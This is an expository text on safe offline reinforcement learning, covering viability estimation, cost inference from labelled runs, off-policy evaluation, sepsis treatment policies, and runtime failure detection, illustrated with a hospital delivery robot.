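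Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, build on FISOR and give the details of the estimate. Each state has a hazard h of −1 if it is safe and 25 if it is a violation. The value of a state is the highest hazard that the best policy would still meet from there, so a viable state has a value of −1 and a lost one has a value of 25. The learner moves its estimate for an action toward

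(1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V(s′)),

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state and γ is the discount factor. The state counts as viable if its estimate is at or below zero. To avoid relying on untried actions, the method computes V with the lopsided loss from implicit Q-learning, turned around so that V moves toward the least hazardous logged action.

These approximations move the boundary between safe and lost states. Suppose half the logged actions in some state are safe, with a value of −1, and the other half lead to a violation, with a value of almost 25. If the loss gives the safe side a weight of 0.9, V comes out at about 1.6. Because this is above zero, the learner treats the state as lost, even though half the logged actions there were safe. Discounting can cause the opposite error. With γ = 0.99, the value of a lost state falls below zero if the violation is more than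 about 324 steps away, so the learner treats the state as safe.

### Removing states in rounds, from a log

Wang and Zhang's method, Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), replaces these values with yes-or-no labels and works in rounds, as in the grid. In each round, a logged transition counts as a success if it involved no violation and led to a state that was kept in the previous round. A neural network estimates what share of the logged actions in each state are successes. The method removes a state if this share is below a threshold (10% in the experiments).

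A state removed by mistake never comes back, and its removal can cause the states that lead to it to be removed too. MoViL therefore keeps a state through the first k rounds, whatever the network estimates, if a logged run continued from that state for k steps without a violation. The rounds stop when the share of surviving states among held-out data levels off, which takes between 20 and 100 rounds unless it reaches the maximum first.

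With exact knowledge of the environment and mild continuity conditions, the rounds converge to the set of viable states. The theorem for learning from a log needs stronger assumptions. One is that, in every state of some safe group, the logged drivers chose an action that stayed in the group at least a fraction α of the time. If the network underestimates shares by at most 3 percentage points and overestimates them by less than 10, a threshold of 10% works for any α of at least 13%. MoViL then keeps the whole group, and after k rounds it has removed every state from which a violation within k steps is unavoidable.

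The theorem no longer guarantees that the method will keep a safe state if drivers rarely took the safe way out of it. For example, if 95% of runs through a narrow gap ended in a collision and 5% got through, the method may remove states around the gap, which reduces freedom somewhat but isn't dangerous.

The theorem's other main assumption is that transitions are deterministic, and it can be dangerous if this is false. Suppose the robot slides on the spill only half the time. Then some logged runs cross it in the right lane without harm, and MoViL treats them as proof that the crossing is viable. The network outputs a success rate of about 50%, far above the threshold, so those states stay on the list. Floors, tires and pedestrians all behave somewhat randomly, so this assumption would probably be the first to fail in a hospital.

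### Checking each action

MoViL uses the learned set to check actions proposed by a separate policy. To build that policy, it discards logged runs with a cost above 10, keeps the 20% of the remaining runs with the highest reward, and trains the policy to imitate them. Before the robot acts, two networks each estimate the probability that the proposed action causes no violation and leads to a state in the set. The robot carries out the action if the lower estimate is at least 0.99.

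If the action fails, MoViL generates nine variations on it and picks whichever of the ten has the lowest predicted cost. It doesn't check the replacement, so when every candidate is bad, the robot carries out the least bad one. Because all the candidates are based on the clone's proposal, they may not include a sharp left turn. The cost prediction also assumes that the logged drivers take over afterwards, when in fact the clone does.

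The check only partly protects against chance. On the half-slippery spill, it would reject an action with a 50% risk of going over the edge. But one step earlier, it would accept an action that reliably leads onto the spill, because the spill is wrongly in the set. The robot would then have no safe action left by the time the check rejects an action.

### Results on 17 tasks

Wang and Zhang first tested the learned set on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can avoid a round obstacle only by steering. For this problem, they could calculate the viable states almost exactly. FVI, the last method in the table, learns with full knowledge of how the car moves.

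| Method | Lost states judged viable | Viable states judged lost | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |

MoViL's set is the most accurate overall. But FISOR never judged a lost state viable, and beside a stairwell that is the worse mistake.

In eight of the 17 DSRL tasks, simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run or circle within boundaries. In the other nine, a simulated car drives in traffic. LSPC and GSCO are recent methods that choose actions through a generative model of the log. Costs are shown as multiples of the limit, so any cost up to 1 counts as safe.

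| Method | Tasks within the limit | Reward, robots | Cost, robots | Reward, driving | Cost, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 13 | 0.33 | 3.10 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| CDT | 6 | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| FISOR | 16 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| LSPC | 9 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| GSCO | 17 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| MoViL | 17 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

MoViL and GSCO both stayed within the limit on every task, and MoViL earned noticeably more reward on the driving tasks. MoViL's check on actions contributed to these results. On the eight robot tasks, the clone alone earned the most reward, but its cost was close to the limit. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost earned much less reward and still had a higher cost than the full method.

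These results still fall short of the goal of no violations. The limit is a total cost of 10 per run, and MoViL averaged 0.04 of that limit on the robot tasks, or 0.4 per run. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, that average could mean four one-step violations in every ten runs, or one run in fifty with 20 unsafe steps. Each task had only 60 test runs, too few to reveal rare violations.

### Logs without accidents

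FISOR and MoViL both work backward from recorded violations. A hospital's logs might contain none, because people usually step in before an accident. If the porter grabs the robot each time it reaches the right lane at meter 43, the log ends in a safe state. FISOR's hazard is then −1 for every logged state, so all of them look viable.

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how much unsafe data matters by removing all of it from the logs for 17 simulated tasks, 12 in navigation and 5 with speed limits. FISOR then exceeded the cost limit on every task, with an average cost more than ten times the limit. Plain cloning also failed on all 17, even though it copied only safe steps.

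This seems to contradict the survival-instinct results, where cutting runs short made the agents safer, but the two kinds of learner treat the end of a recording differently. A pessimistic reward learner assigns a lower value to whatever led up to the missing data. FISOR's hazard estimate doesn't penalize missing data, so an interrupted run looks as safe as a completed one. The reward learners still failed on the circling tasks, so pessimism doesn't reliably make up for violations missing from the data.

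Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, supplies the violations artificially:

1. A set of networks learns from the log to predict the next state after each action.
2. A language model reads a description of the task and the safety rule, and writes a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. Its instructions are to be stricter than the rule.
3. Starting from logged states, the current policy acts inside the learned model, with random noise added to its actions. The method keeps the imagined runs that the program labels unsafe.
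4. A hazard estimate like FISOR's learns from the log and the imagined violations together. For imagined steps, it uses the worst of the networks' predictions.

The policy itself still learns its reward and its actions only from the real log, which limits the damage from errors in the model.

In the corridor, the rule might be that no wheel may go over the edge, and the program might label anything within half a meter of the edge as unsafe. Besides adding caution, the extra margin reduces the number of steps between a lost state and the first state labeled unsafe, so the model doesn't have to predict as far ahead. In Xue and colleagues' analysis, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of predicted steps times the model's error.

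They added PROCO to three existing methods. CAPS originally chose among several trained policies according to the current cost limit. The version used here was adapted to forbid violations. All the results come from logs without unsafe data.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 17 | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 0.50 | 10.70 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
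| CAPS | 1 | 0.38 | 4.96 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| LSPC | 2 | 0.38 | 6.99 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 0.19 | 1.44 |

The improvement in safety is large, but FISOR lost almost three-quarters of its reward and then earned much less than plain cloning, which averaged 0.36. Some of the lost reward probably came from dangerous driving, but a hospital would still notice slower deliveries.

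PROCO also uses a little violation data. For each task, Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe samples to test the language model's program. If the program didn't label all of them unsafe, or if it labeled too many safe states unsafe, the language model had to try again. Safety was poor without this testing, and also when the language model wasn't told to be stricter than the rule. Programs written by DeepSeek R1 led to less safe policies than those written by OpenAI's o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

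The assumption about the learned model is the most likely to fail. The strongest theorem requires the networks' predictions to include the true outcome of every action. If nobody ever recorded the robot on a wet floor, all the networks may predict that it will steer normally there, and in the imagined runs the robot will cross the spill without sliding. In the navigation tasks, where motion was harder to predict, longer imagined runs made the policies less safe. The program also can't label a danger that the description doesn't mention.

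### Learning from runs that people label as bad

Logs often don't record a cost for each step, but people can still identify whole runs that went wrong, such as a drive that ended in a complaint. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) removed all rewards and costs from its data and used 50 runs labeled undesirable and 200 unlabeled runs, some good and some bad.

A label on a whole run doesn't show which step was at fault, and an unlabeled run might be just as bad. SafeMIL therefore draws K runs from the labeled set and K from the unlabeled set, and trains a cost function to give the labeled group the higher average total cost. It then trains a policy to imitate the unlabeled runs, giving much less weight to those with a high learned cost.

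If a fraction α of the unlabeled runs are good, a group of K contains at least one good run with probability

1 − (1 − α)^K.

With α = 0.1, this probability is 10% for a single run, 81% for 16 runs and 99.9% for 64. By the theorem, the labeled group has the higher cost with this probability, provided that all undesirable runs cost about the same. That condition could easily fail. If the porter reported 50 runs that each put a wheel over the edge for one step, while most of the unlabeled runs did so for 20 steps, the unlabeled group would have the higher cost.

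SafeMIL was clearly safer than the comparison methods on four of six DSRL tasks: the three with speed limits and one navigation task. It was about as safe as them on the other two, though an older method that learns from ranked runs was safer on one. In a swimming task, larger groups gave safer policies up to a point, which is consistent with the formula.

*OSIL*, by Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), estimates future cost with a Q-function trained on the learned cost. Its policy balances copying the unlabeled runs against lowering that estimate, so it can depart from a run when the run becomes risky, whereas SafeMIL can only choose which runs to copy. Averaged over the same six tasks, OSIL's cost was lower than that of the best comparison method by a factor of nearly 2.8, and its safety was close to that of a method trained with the true rewards and costs.

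When Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of labeled runs in one task from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, safety gradually got worse, because fewer runs show fewer kinds of bad behavior. OSIL also assumes that the unlabeled runs earn high rewards, because it learns the task by copying them. If the prototype wandered in most of those runs, OSIL would learn to wander too.

### Why several limits can fit the same runs

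SafeMIL and OSIL infer a cost from examples. Constraint inference is the broader problem of working out which rule a demonstrator was following. If the porter keeps left beside the stairwell even though the middle lane is faster, some limit probably explains the choice, but if the left lane is just as fast, keeping left may only be a habit. A demonstration is therefore evidence of a limit only where breaking the limit would have brought more reward, so the learner has to know the reward to distinguish a limit from a habit.

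Even then, more than one limit may fit the runs. Suppose the log shows that the porter always uses the left lane beside the stairwell and sometimes uses the right lane elsewhere. The log also contains one run, labeled undesirable, in which the prototype veered over the edge at meter 50.

| Possible limit | Fits the log? | What it allows if a trolley blocks the left lane at meter 50 |
|---|---|---|
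| No wheel over the edge | Yes | Passing in the middle or right lane |
| Stay out of the right lane beside the stairwell | Yes | Passing in the middle lane |
| Stay in the left lane beside the stairwell | Yes | Stopping |
| Never use the right lane | No, because the porter does | Not applicable |

More deliveries by the same porter won't show which of the three limits that fit the logs is right, because the porter never drives where they disagree. Choosing the strictest one is cautious, but the robot will then block the corridor whenever the left lane isn't free.

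Labeled runs can also lead to learned limits that are unrelated to safety. If every undesirable run happened on the night shift, a learned cost could depend on how dark the camera image is instead of where the wheels are. Burnwal and colleagues found that OSIL's learned cost matched the true one in most of their tasks, but a hospital has no true cost for comparison. The porter could narrow down the possibilities without anyone driving near the edge by labeling a few simulated runs through the middle and right lanes as acceptable or not.

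## Can a policy be judged before it acts?

Suppose the hospital has trained a new policy on its logs, along with a limit that should keep the robot away from the stairwell. The hospital wants to know how well the policy will perform before the robot leaves its dock. One option is to run closed-loop tests in a simulator, but many hospitals have no accurate simulator of their corridors, and nobody has one of a critically ill patient. **Off-policy evaluation** instead uses data that another policy produced to estimate how the new policy would perform.

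### Reweighting logged runs

Suppose a trolley often blocks the left lane. The drivers in the log stopped 80% of the time and passed it in the middle lane 20% of the time, while the new policy always passes. Importance sampling gives each logged encounter the weight

(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the behavior policy).

A pass gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and a stop gets 0. If 20 of 100 encounters were passes and each had a reward of 10, the estimate is 20 × 5 × 10 / 100 = 10, which is correct. But if 25 of the 100 happened to be passes, the estimate is 12.5, which is more than the reward for any pass. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of encounters, so it gives 10 in both cases. However, in small samples it is biased toward the behavior policy's results.

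The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps, which makes the estimate unreliable when runs are long. Suppose the policy that produced the log chose between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new policy is deterministic. Each matching step doubles the weight, and a single mismatch makes it 0. Over 20 steps, about one run in a million (2²⁰) matches throughout, and that run gets a weight of about a million. The estimate is still right on average, but a log of 10,000 runs has only about a 1% chance of containing a matching run.

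The method works better when the new policy stays close to the old one. If the drivers chose the new policy's action 90% of the time at every step, about one 100-step run in 38,000 would match the new policy throughout. At 99%, more than a third would.

Researchers use the effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights), to measure how much data is left after weighting. With 500 equal weights it is 500, and if one run has nearly all the weight it is about 1. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 for one learned treatment policy, evaluated on 500 patients whose records were held back from training. It was this low because a single patient had a weight of 499.9 out of a total of 500, even with a cap of 20 on the ratio at each step.

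Past data can be too sparse to evaluate a policy that makes even two decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies that choose drugs for stroke patients at two points in their treatment, and the effective sample size was 0.21% of the actual sample size. Doctors had chosen the most common treatment about 35 times as often as the rarest, so a policy that departs from their usual choices soon has few patients whose treatments match its own.

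### Learning the value of a fixed policy

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids these weights by learning a Q-function for the new policy. For each logged transition, it moves Q(s, a) toward

r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the action the new policy would take next. Unlike Q-learning, FQE doesn't take the highest estimate over all actions, so it avoids that source of overestimates. The policy's overall value is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the starting states. FQE can combine parts of many runs, even if none of them matches the new policy from start to finish.

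It still needs coverage, because the estimated value of an action that no driver took is as arbitrary as in Q-learning. The network must also be able to represent the policy's true values.

Reusing the Q-function from training to evaluate a policy inflates the estimate. The policy selects actions to which that Q-function assigns high values, so the errors that led to a choice also raise its score. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that this method gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as FQE's.

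A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct it. For a single decision, it averages

prediction for the new policy's action + weight × (logged reward − prediction for the logged action).

Suppose the model predicts a value of 8 for passing the trolley, but the true value is 10. With 20 passes in 100 encounters, the average correction is 20 × 5 × 2 / 100 = 2, which brings the estimate to 10. With 25 passes, the estimate is 10.5, compared with 12.5 for plain importance sampling. With enough coverage, the method is right on average if either the model or the behavior policy's probabilities are right. The weights still multiply over longer runs, so with a poor model the estimates can vary nearly as much as those from importance sampling.

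### When the log omits the reason for an action

All three methods assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. This assumption can fail in intensive care, where doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, if the log doesn't fully record how sick each patient was. Here are some invented numbers for a drug that helps severely ill patients and has no effect on the others.

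| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 36 of 80 (45%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 38 of 100 (38%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

If the log leaves out severity, the drug appears to double the death rate. A larger log would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The hospital robot has the same problem because only the porter can hear the footsteps.

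Severity of illness can distort an evaluation through the reward, even when it is recorded. Rhee used the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, with a reward that depended mainly on disability after three months. Much of that disability reflects how ill the patient was on arrival. A model without treatment data could predict 70% of the variation in disability. Rhee subtracted this prediction from the reward and ran FQE again.

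| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability after three months | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability, minus the predicted part | 0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, both minus the predicted part | 0.0025 | 0.291 |

The second row is weaker evidence for the new policy than it looks, because the gain was no longer statistically significant after the subtraction. The row's E-value of 18.37 means that a hidden factor would need a very strong link to both treatment and outcome to explain the result away, but it doesn't test whether the reward itself is misleading. Rhee treats the subtraction as a stress test, so the loss of significance doesn't prove that the policy has no benefit.

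### Two routes to a guarantee

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed a test that a policy must pass before deployment. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as the old policy's, and a confidence level, such as 95%. The algorithm finds a promising policy with one part of the logged data and uses the other part to calculate a lower bound on the policy's performance. If the bound is below the chosen minimum, the algorithm returns no policy, and the old one stays in use.

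Suppose the old policy earns 90 per run, and the new one appears to earn 94 with a standard deviation of 20. If the estimate follows a bell curve, the 95% lower bound is 94 − 1.645 × 20/√n, where n is the number of matching runs. The bound exceeds 90 once there are 68 matching runs. If one run in 38,000 matches, the log must contain about 2.6 million runs, which would take about 140 years to collect at 50 deliveries a day.

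Assuming a bell curve is doubtful when a few runs can have enormous weights. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, doesn't make this assumption and requires knowing only the largest possible weight. With this bound, the 20-step example would require about 16 quadrillion runs to estimate a success rate to within one percentage point. Thomas and colleagues developed a bound that works better with rare large weights. They also offered approximate tests that need less data but don't strictly guarantee the result.

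The other approach lets the new policy differ from the old one only where the log has enough data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced this method, called SPIBB, which counts how often the log contains each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the old policy. It can move the remaining probability to whichever action looks best among those that meet the threshold. With high probability, the new policy is at most a small margin worse than the old one, and a higher threshold makes that margin smaller.

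Suppose that in one state of the middle lane, the log has 24 moves straight ahead, 12 to the left and 4 to the right. With a threshold of 10, the old policy's 10% chance of veering right is fixed. The new policy can put the other 90% on going left, but it will still veer right, toward the stairwell, one time in ten. SPIBB guarantees that the new policy will be about as good as the old one, so it also keeps the old policy's rare bad actions. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that can drop a rarely tried action if it looks bad, but can't choose it more often than the old policy did. This variant did better in experiments, but the safety proof covers the stricter version.

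The 2019 paper used a threshold of 10 in its experiments because that value gave the best compromise between safety and improvement. This threshold is practical for average performance, but ten examples provide little information about accidents. If an action causes a fall 5% of the time, ten examples have a 60% chance of including no fall.

### Showing that disasters are rare

If a log contains no falls, importance sampling estimates the new policy's risk of falling as zero, because any weighted average of zeros is zero. The calculated uncertainty is also zero. A Q-function trained on the same costs will tend to predict zero everywhere. The hospital therefore needs to ask how high the true risk could be even though the data contain no falls.

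If the chance of a disaster is q per run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below q, this must be at most 5%, which gives

n ≈ 3/q.

Supporting a claim that the disaster rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a disaster. If one disaster occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million runs. One robot would take 164 years to complete 3 million runs, while a fleet of 1,000 would take 60 days.

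The runs must also be independent and representative. Three million deliveries on dry floors provide little evidence about wet ones, and a fault that affects the whole fleet at once can invalidate the calculation. If the hospital updates the policy, the old runs are direct evidence only where the new version behaves the same way. The same is true of logged runs from the porter, so even a log of 3 million runs can have a far smaller effective sample size.

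A simulator can produce dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then weight the results to match their true frequency. This can require far fewer runs, but someone has to know how often each situation really occurs, and the simulator must include it.

### What the AI Clinician's records showed

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common subject for off-policy evaluation. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but often disagree about doses and timing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used intensive care records to learn a policy for giving both treatments. The "AI Clinician" scored treatments from −100 to +100 and searched for those with the highest expected 90-day survival.

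According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the system analyzed 96,000 patients' records, and its decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. No patient had been treated on the system's recommendation, so this comparison is an estimate. Rhee notes that the reported survival gains were calculated with weighted importance sampling, and that the paper reports no check using fitted Q evaluation (FQE).

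Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations. This is encouraging, but patients who respond normally may be more likely both to get a standard dose and to survive. The invented drug example shows how such a pattern can arise without the treatment causing it.

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues examined the system's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether they were optimal. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues responded with further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

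Later research raised another problem, with how studies divide time. Sepsis studies usually group records into four-hour steps, which can hide whether a patient's blood pressure fell before or after a change of dose. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got the best and most stable results overall with steps of one or two hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used simulated trials to show that policies trained on a fixed schedule can adapt poorly to irregular decision times. Standard evaluation on data with the same fixed schedule didn't detect this weakness, so such an evaluation could help justify a clinical trial too early.

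The AI Clinician has since moved closer to use with patients. Veeva's trial listing *AI Clinician XP2* describes a first study in which researchers showed off-duty doctors anonymized patient data and the system's output. This tested whether the recommendations looked safe without affecting anyone's care. In the follow-up study, researchers planned to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. A registry copy of the listing, last updated in February 2023, describes an observational study with 64 planned participants and an unknown status. A study of that size could reveal practical problems, but it couldn't show that the policy saves lives.

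### A rule for starting vasopressin

The OVISS study had more data and a narrower question. Patients in septic shock, where sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure, usually receive norepinephrine first. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to develop a rule for deciding each hour whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. They trained the rule on 3,608 patients in California and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

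The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, while their doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, typically 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Weighted importance sampling gave the rule a higher expected reward. In a separate analysis, the odds of death were 19% lower when the doctors' decisions matched the rule than when they didn't.

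That result compares patients whose doctors happened to agree or disagree with the rule, after adjusting for recorded differences between them. Kalimouttou and colleagues checked how well it held up:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Hospital and unit features added (Pittsburgh data) | 0.87 | 0.75–1.01 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79–1.11 |
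| False outcome: death in an odd or even hour | 1.17 | 0.94–1.44 |

The last row should be close to 1, because a treatment rule can't affect whether someone dies in an odd or even hour. The interval includes 1, so the study passes this check, but the interval is too wide to rule out a sizable bias. The main result lost statistical significance with two-hour steps and with equal weights for the parts of the reward. Its E-value was 1.46, so a hidden factor that raised both the chance of matching the rule and the chance of survival by about half could explain the whole association.

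Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that the model omits several factors, including antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. They also criticize the reward, which was −20 for death and +1 for a reduction in norepinephrine. If nothing else counted, a patient whose dose fell in 21 separate hours before death would have a positive total. They are also cautious because earlier randomized trials, taken together, suggest that drugs of this type reduce the risk of death by 5%, with an interval that includes no benefit.

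The study compared its rule with simple ones, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7, and these did worse than the doctors. But Murray and colleagues think those rules start vasopressin too late to be useful comparisons. They suggest a norepinephrine threshold of 0.25, which is close to the dose at which the learned rule typically starts vasopressin. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether patients would benefit from a learned policy or just from a lower threshold.

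### Trials on patients

Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before doctors use the rule at the bedside, and HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce it in clinics. A trial called VASSPR has tested two fixed thresholds for starting vasopressin in patients. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025), thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between recommending vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1 and at 0.4, in a randomly chosen order. Doctors could override the recommendation.

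The calendar determined which threshold a hospital recommended, so sicker patients were no more likely to be assigned to one threshold than the other. This accounts for hidden causes in a way that no reanalysis of old records can. The researchers expected 2,050 patients to give them an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, lists July 2026 as the primary completion date and December 2027 as the completion date for the full study.

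VASSPR can show whether starting earlier helps, but not whether OVISS's individualized rule is better than a fixed threshold. A trial of this size also cannot rule out rare harms. If none of 1,025 patients who received one of the strategies had a particular side effect, its true rate could still be about 1 in 340.

In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed a steroid-dosing policy from hospital records alone. They trained it with conservative Q-learning on one set of records and validated it on another.

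A randomized trial reported by Clinical Trials Arena did test an AI system during sepsis care, but the system gave doctors feedback on whether they were following a standard treatment protocol. Compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it. The feedback had no significant effect on intensive care admissions or 30-day mortality, though with 301 patients, the trial could easily have missed a benefit of the size VASSPR was designed to detect.

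## What should a system do in a state its demonstrators never visited?

A policy can pass every evaluation on past data and still meet a situation on its first day that no record contains. Suppose the power fails as the hospital robot approaches the stairwell, and the porter had only ever driven it with the lights on. One porter would creep along the left wall in the dark, and another would stop. If both drive the same way in the light, their recordings are identical, so a learner ends up with the same policy from either. In the dark, that policy can match at most one of them. Even if it chooses at random, it will differ from at least one of them at least half the time.

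More recordings made in the light wouldn't help. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, point out that even unlimited data can't determine the expert's actions in states that never appear in the recordings.

The robot can generalize, stop or ask a person to take over. Generalizing means acting as it would in similar, familiar states, and this is often right. If someone hangs a poster in the corridor, the camera images are new but the right action is the same. Stopping and asking for help are both forms of **abstention**. A robot that abstained at every new poster would make few deliveries, so it needs to tell harmless novelty from dangerous novelty.

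### Detecting trouble while the robot is running

A detector can measure disagreement among networks, as EnsembleDAgger does, or how far the current camera image is from the training data. FIPER, introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), combines a measure of novelty with a measure of the policy's uncertainty.

FIPER measures novelty with two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful runs. Their outputs stay close on familiar observations but tend to differ on unfamiliar ones.

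FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many possible action sequences for the same observation and calculating how scattered they are. A robot that can pass a trolley on either side may propose two very different paths, which is no cause for alarm if the proposals form two tight clusters. FIPER therefore measures this scatter with entropy, which is low for tight clusters even when they are far apart. It raises an alarm only if novelty and uncertainty both stay high over a short period.

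Römer and colleagues tested this on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, and changed the objects or starting positions to provoke failures. The table gives averages over all five. The last row shows results for an older method that measures only the distance from clusters of familiar observations.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
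|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% |
| Either signal, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% |
| Distance from familiar data | about 98% | 76% |

The older method catches nearly every failure, but only because it raises an alarm on most runs. Requiring both signals is much more useful, but the robot would still stop needlessly on a third of its good runs, often enough to frustrate hospital staff.

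The stricter threshold comes from conformal prediction, which limits false alarms by ranking past runs. Suppose we record the highest score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes clear that this guarantee requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Römer and colleagues set target false-alarm rates of 1% to 10% but got 16%, probably because many of their test scenes were unfamiliar. The guarantee doesn't apply to the sensitive threshold. It also doesn't limit missed failures, because that would require calibrating on examples of failure.

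### Detectors on unfamiliar tasks

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured how much worse failure detectors perform on new tasks. Their detector, VLA-TuG, uses the internal activations of a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They cut off each failed training run at the moment of failure so that the detector would learn the signs that precede it.

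A detector's score is the average share of failures it caught in time, across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random would score about 20% at best. In simulation, VLA-TuG scored 68% on familiar tasks and 39% on tasks that required a skill missing from its training data. On a real robot, its score fell from 48% on familiar tasks to 26% on unfamiliar ones, which is not much better than chance. Even so, it had the highest score of the methods compared on both sets of unfamiliar tasks.

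Podolinsky and colleagues also set thresholds to limit both false alarms and missed failures. If the calibration data can't support both limits, their method returns no threshold, which warns the operator before the robot starts work. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated tests, depending on the limits. When the method returned a threshold, the false-alarm limit held on unfamiliar tasks in 40% to 86% of tests, compared with at most 21% for standard conformal methods.

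Failures also take different forms. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) found that one of its two signals worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements, and the other when the robot kept retrying the same action. Only the two signals combined were reliable across tasks.

### What an alarm is worth

An accurate alarm can come too late to help. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated robot arm at regular points during its runs. They restarted the simulation from those points more than 128,000 times, either letting the policy continue or first running a scripted recovery that backed the arm away.

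In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a saved point from which continuing had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. The number rose to 34 when the system could either continue or use a scripted recovery. In the other 32 runs, neither option reached 50% from any saved point, so an earlier alarm wouldn't have been enough. The same recovery script made success less likely in some other conditions.

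They also compared the time lost by stopping and resetting with the time lost by never intervening. A correct alarm saves the time the robot would have wasted before the run timed out, while a false alarm adds the time for a reset and a new attempt. Even an ideal detector that identified every failure immediately would save time overall only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0% to 3.3%. FIPER's false-alarm rates were much higher, though on different tasks.

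The calculation changes if a failure does more than waste time. Suppose one hospital delivery in 1,000 would end in a fall down the stairs, a fall is as bad as 500 interrupted deliveries, and stopping always prevents it. A detector that catches 91% of these falls is then worth using if it interrupts fewer than about 46% of good deliveries. A false-alarm rate of 35% is therefore acceptable.

But only about one alarm in 385 would be real, and a porter who has answered hundreds of false alarms may not take the next one seriously. Podolinsky and colleagues could guarantee that 58% to 71% of alarms were real because their robots failed often. With one failure per 1,000 runs, the highest share the same formula could guarantee would be 1%.

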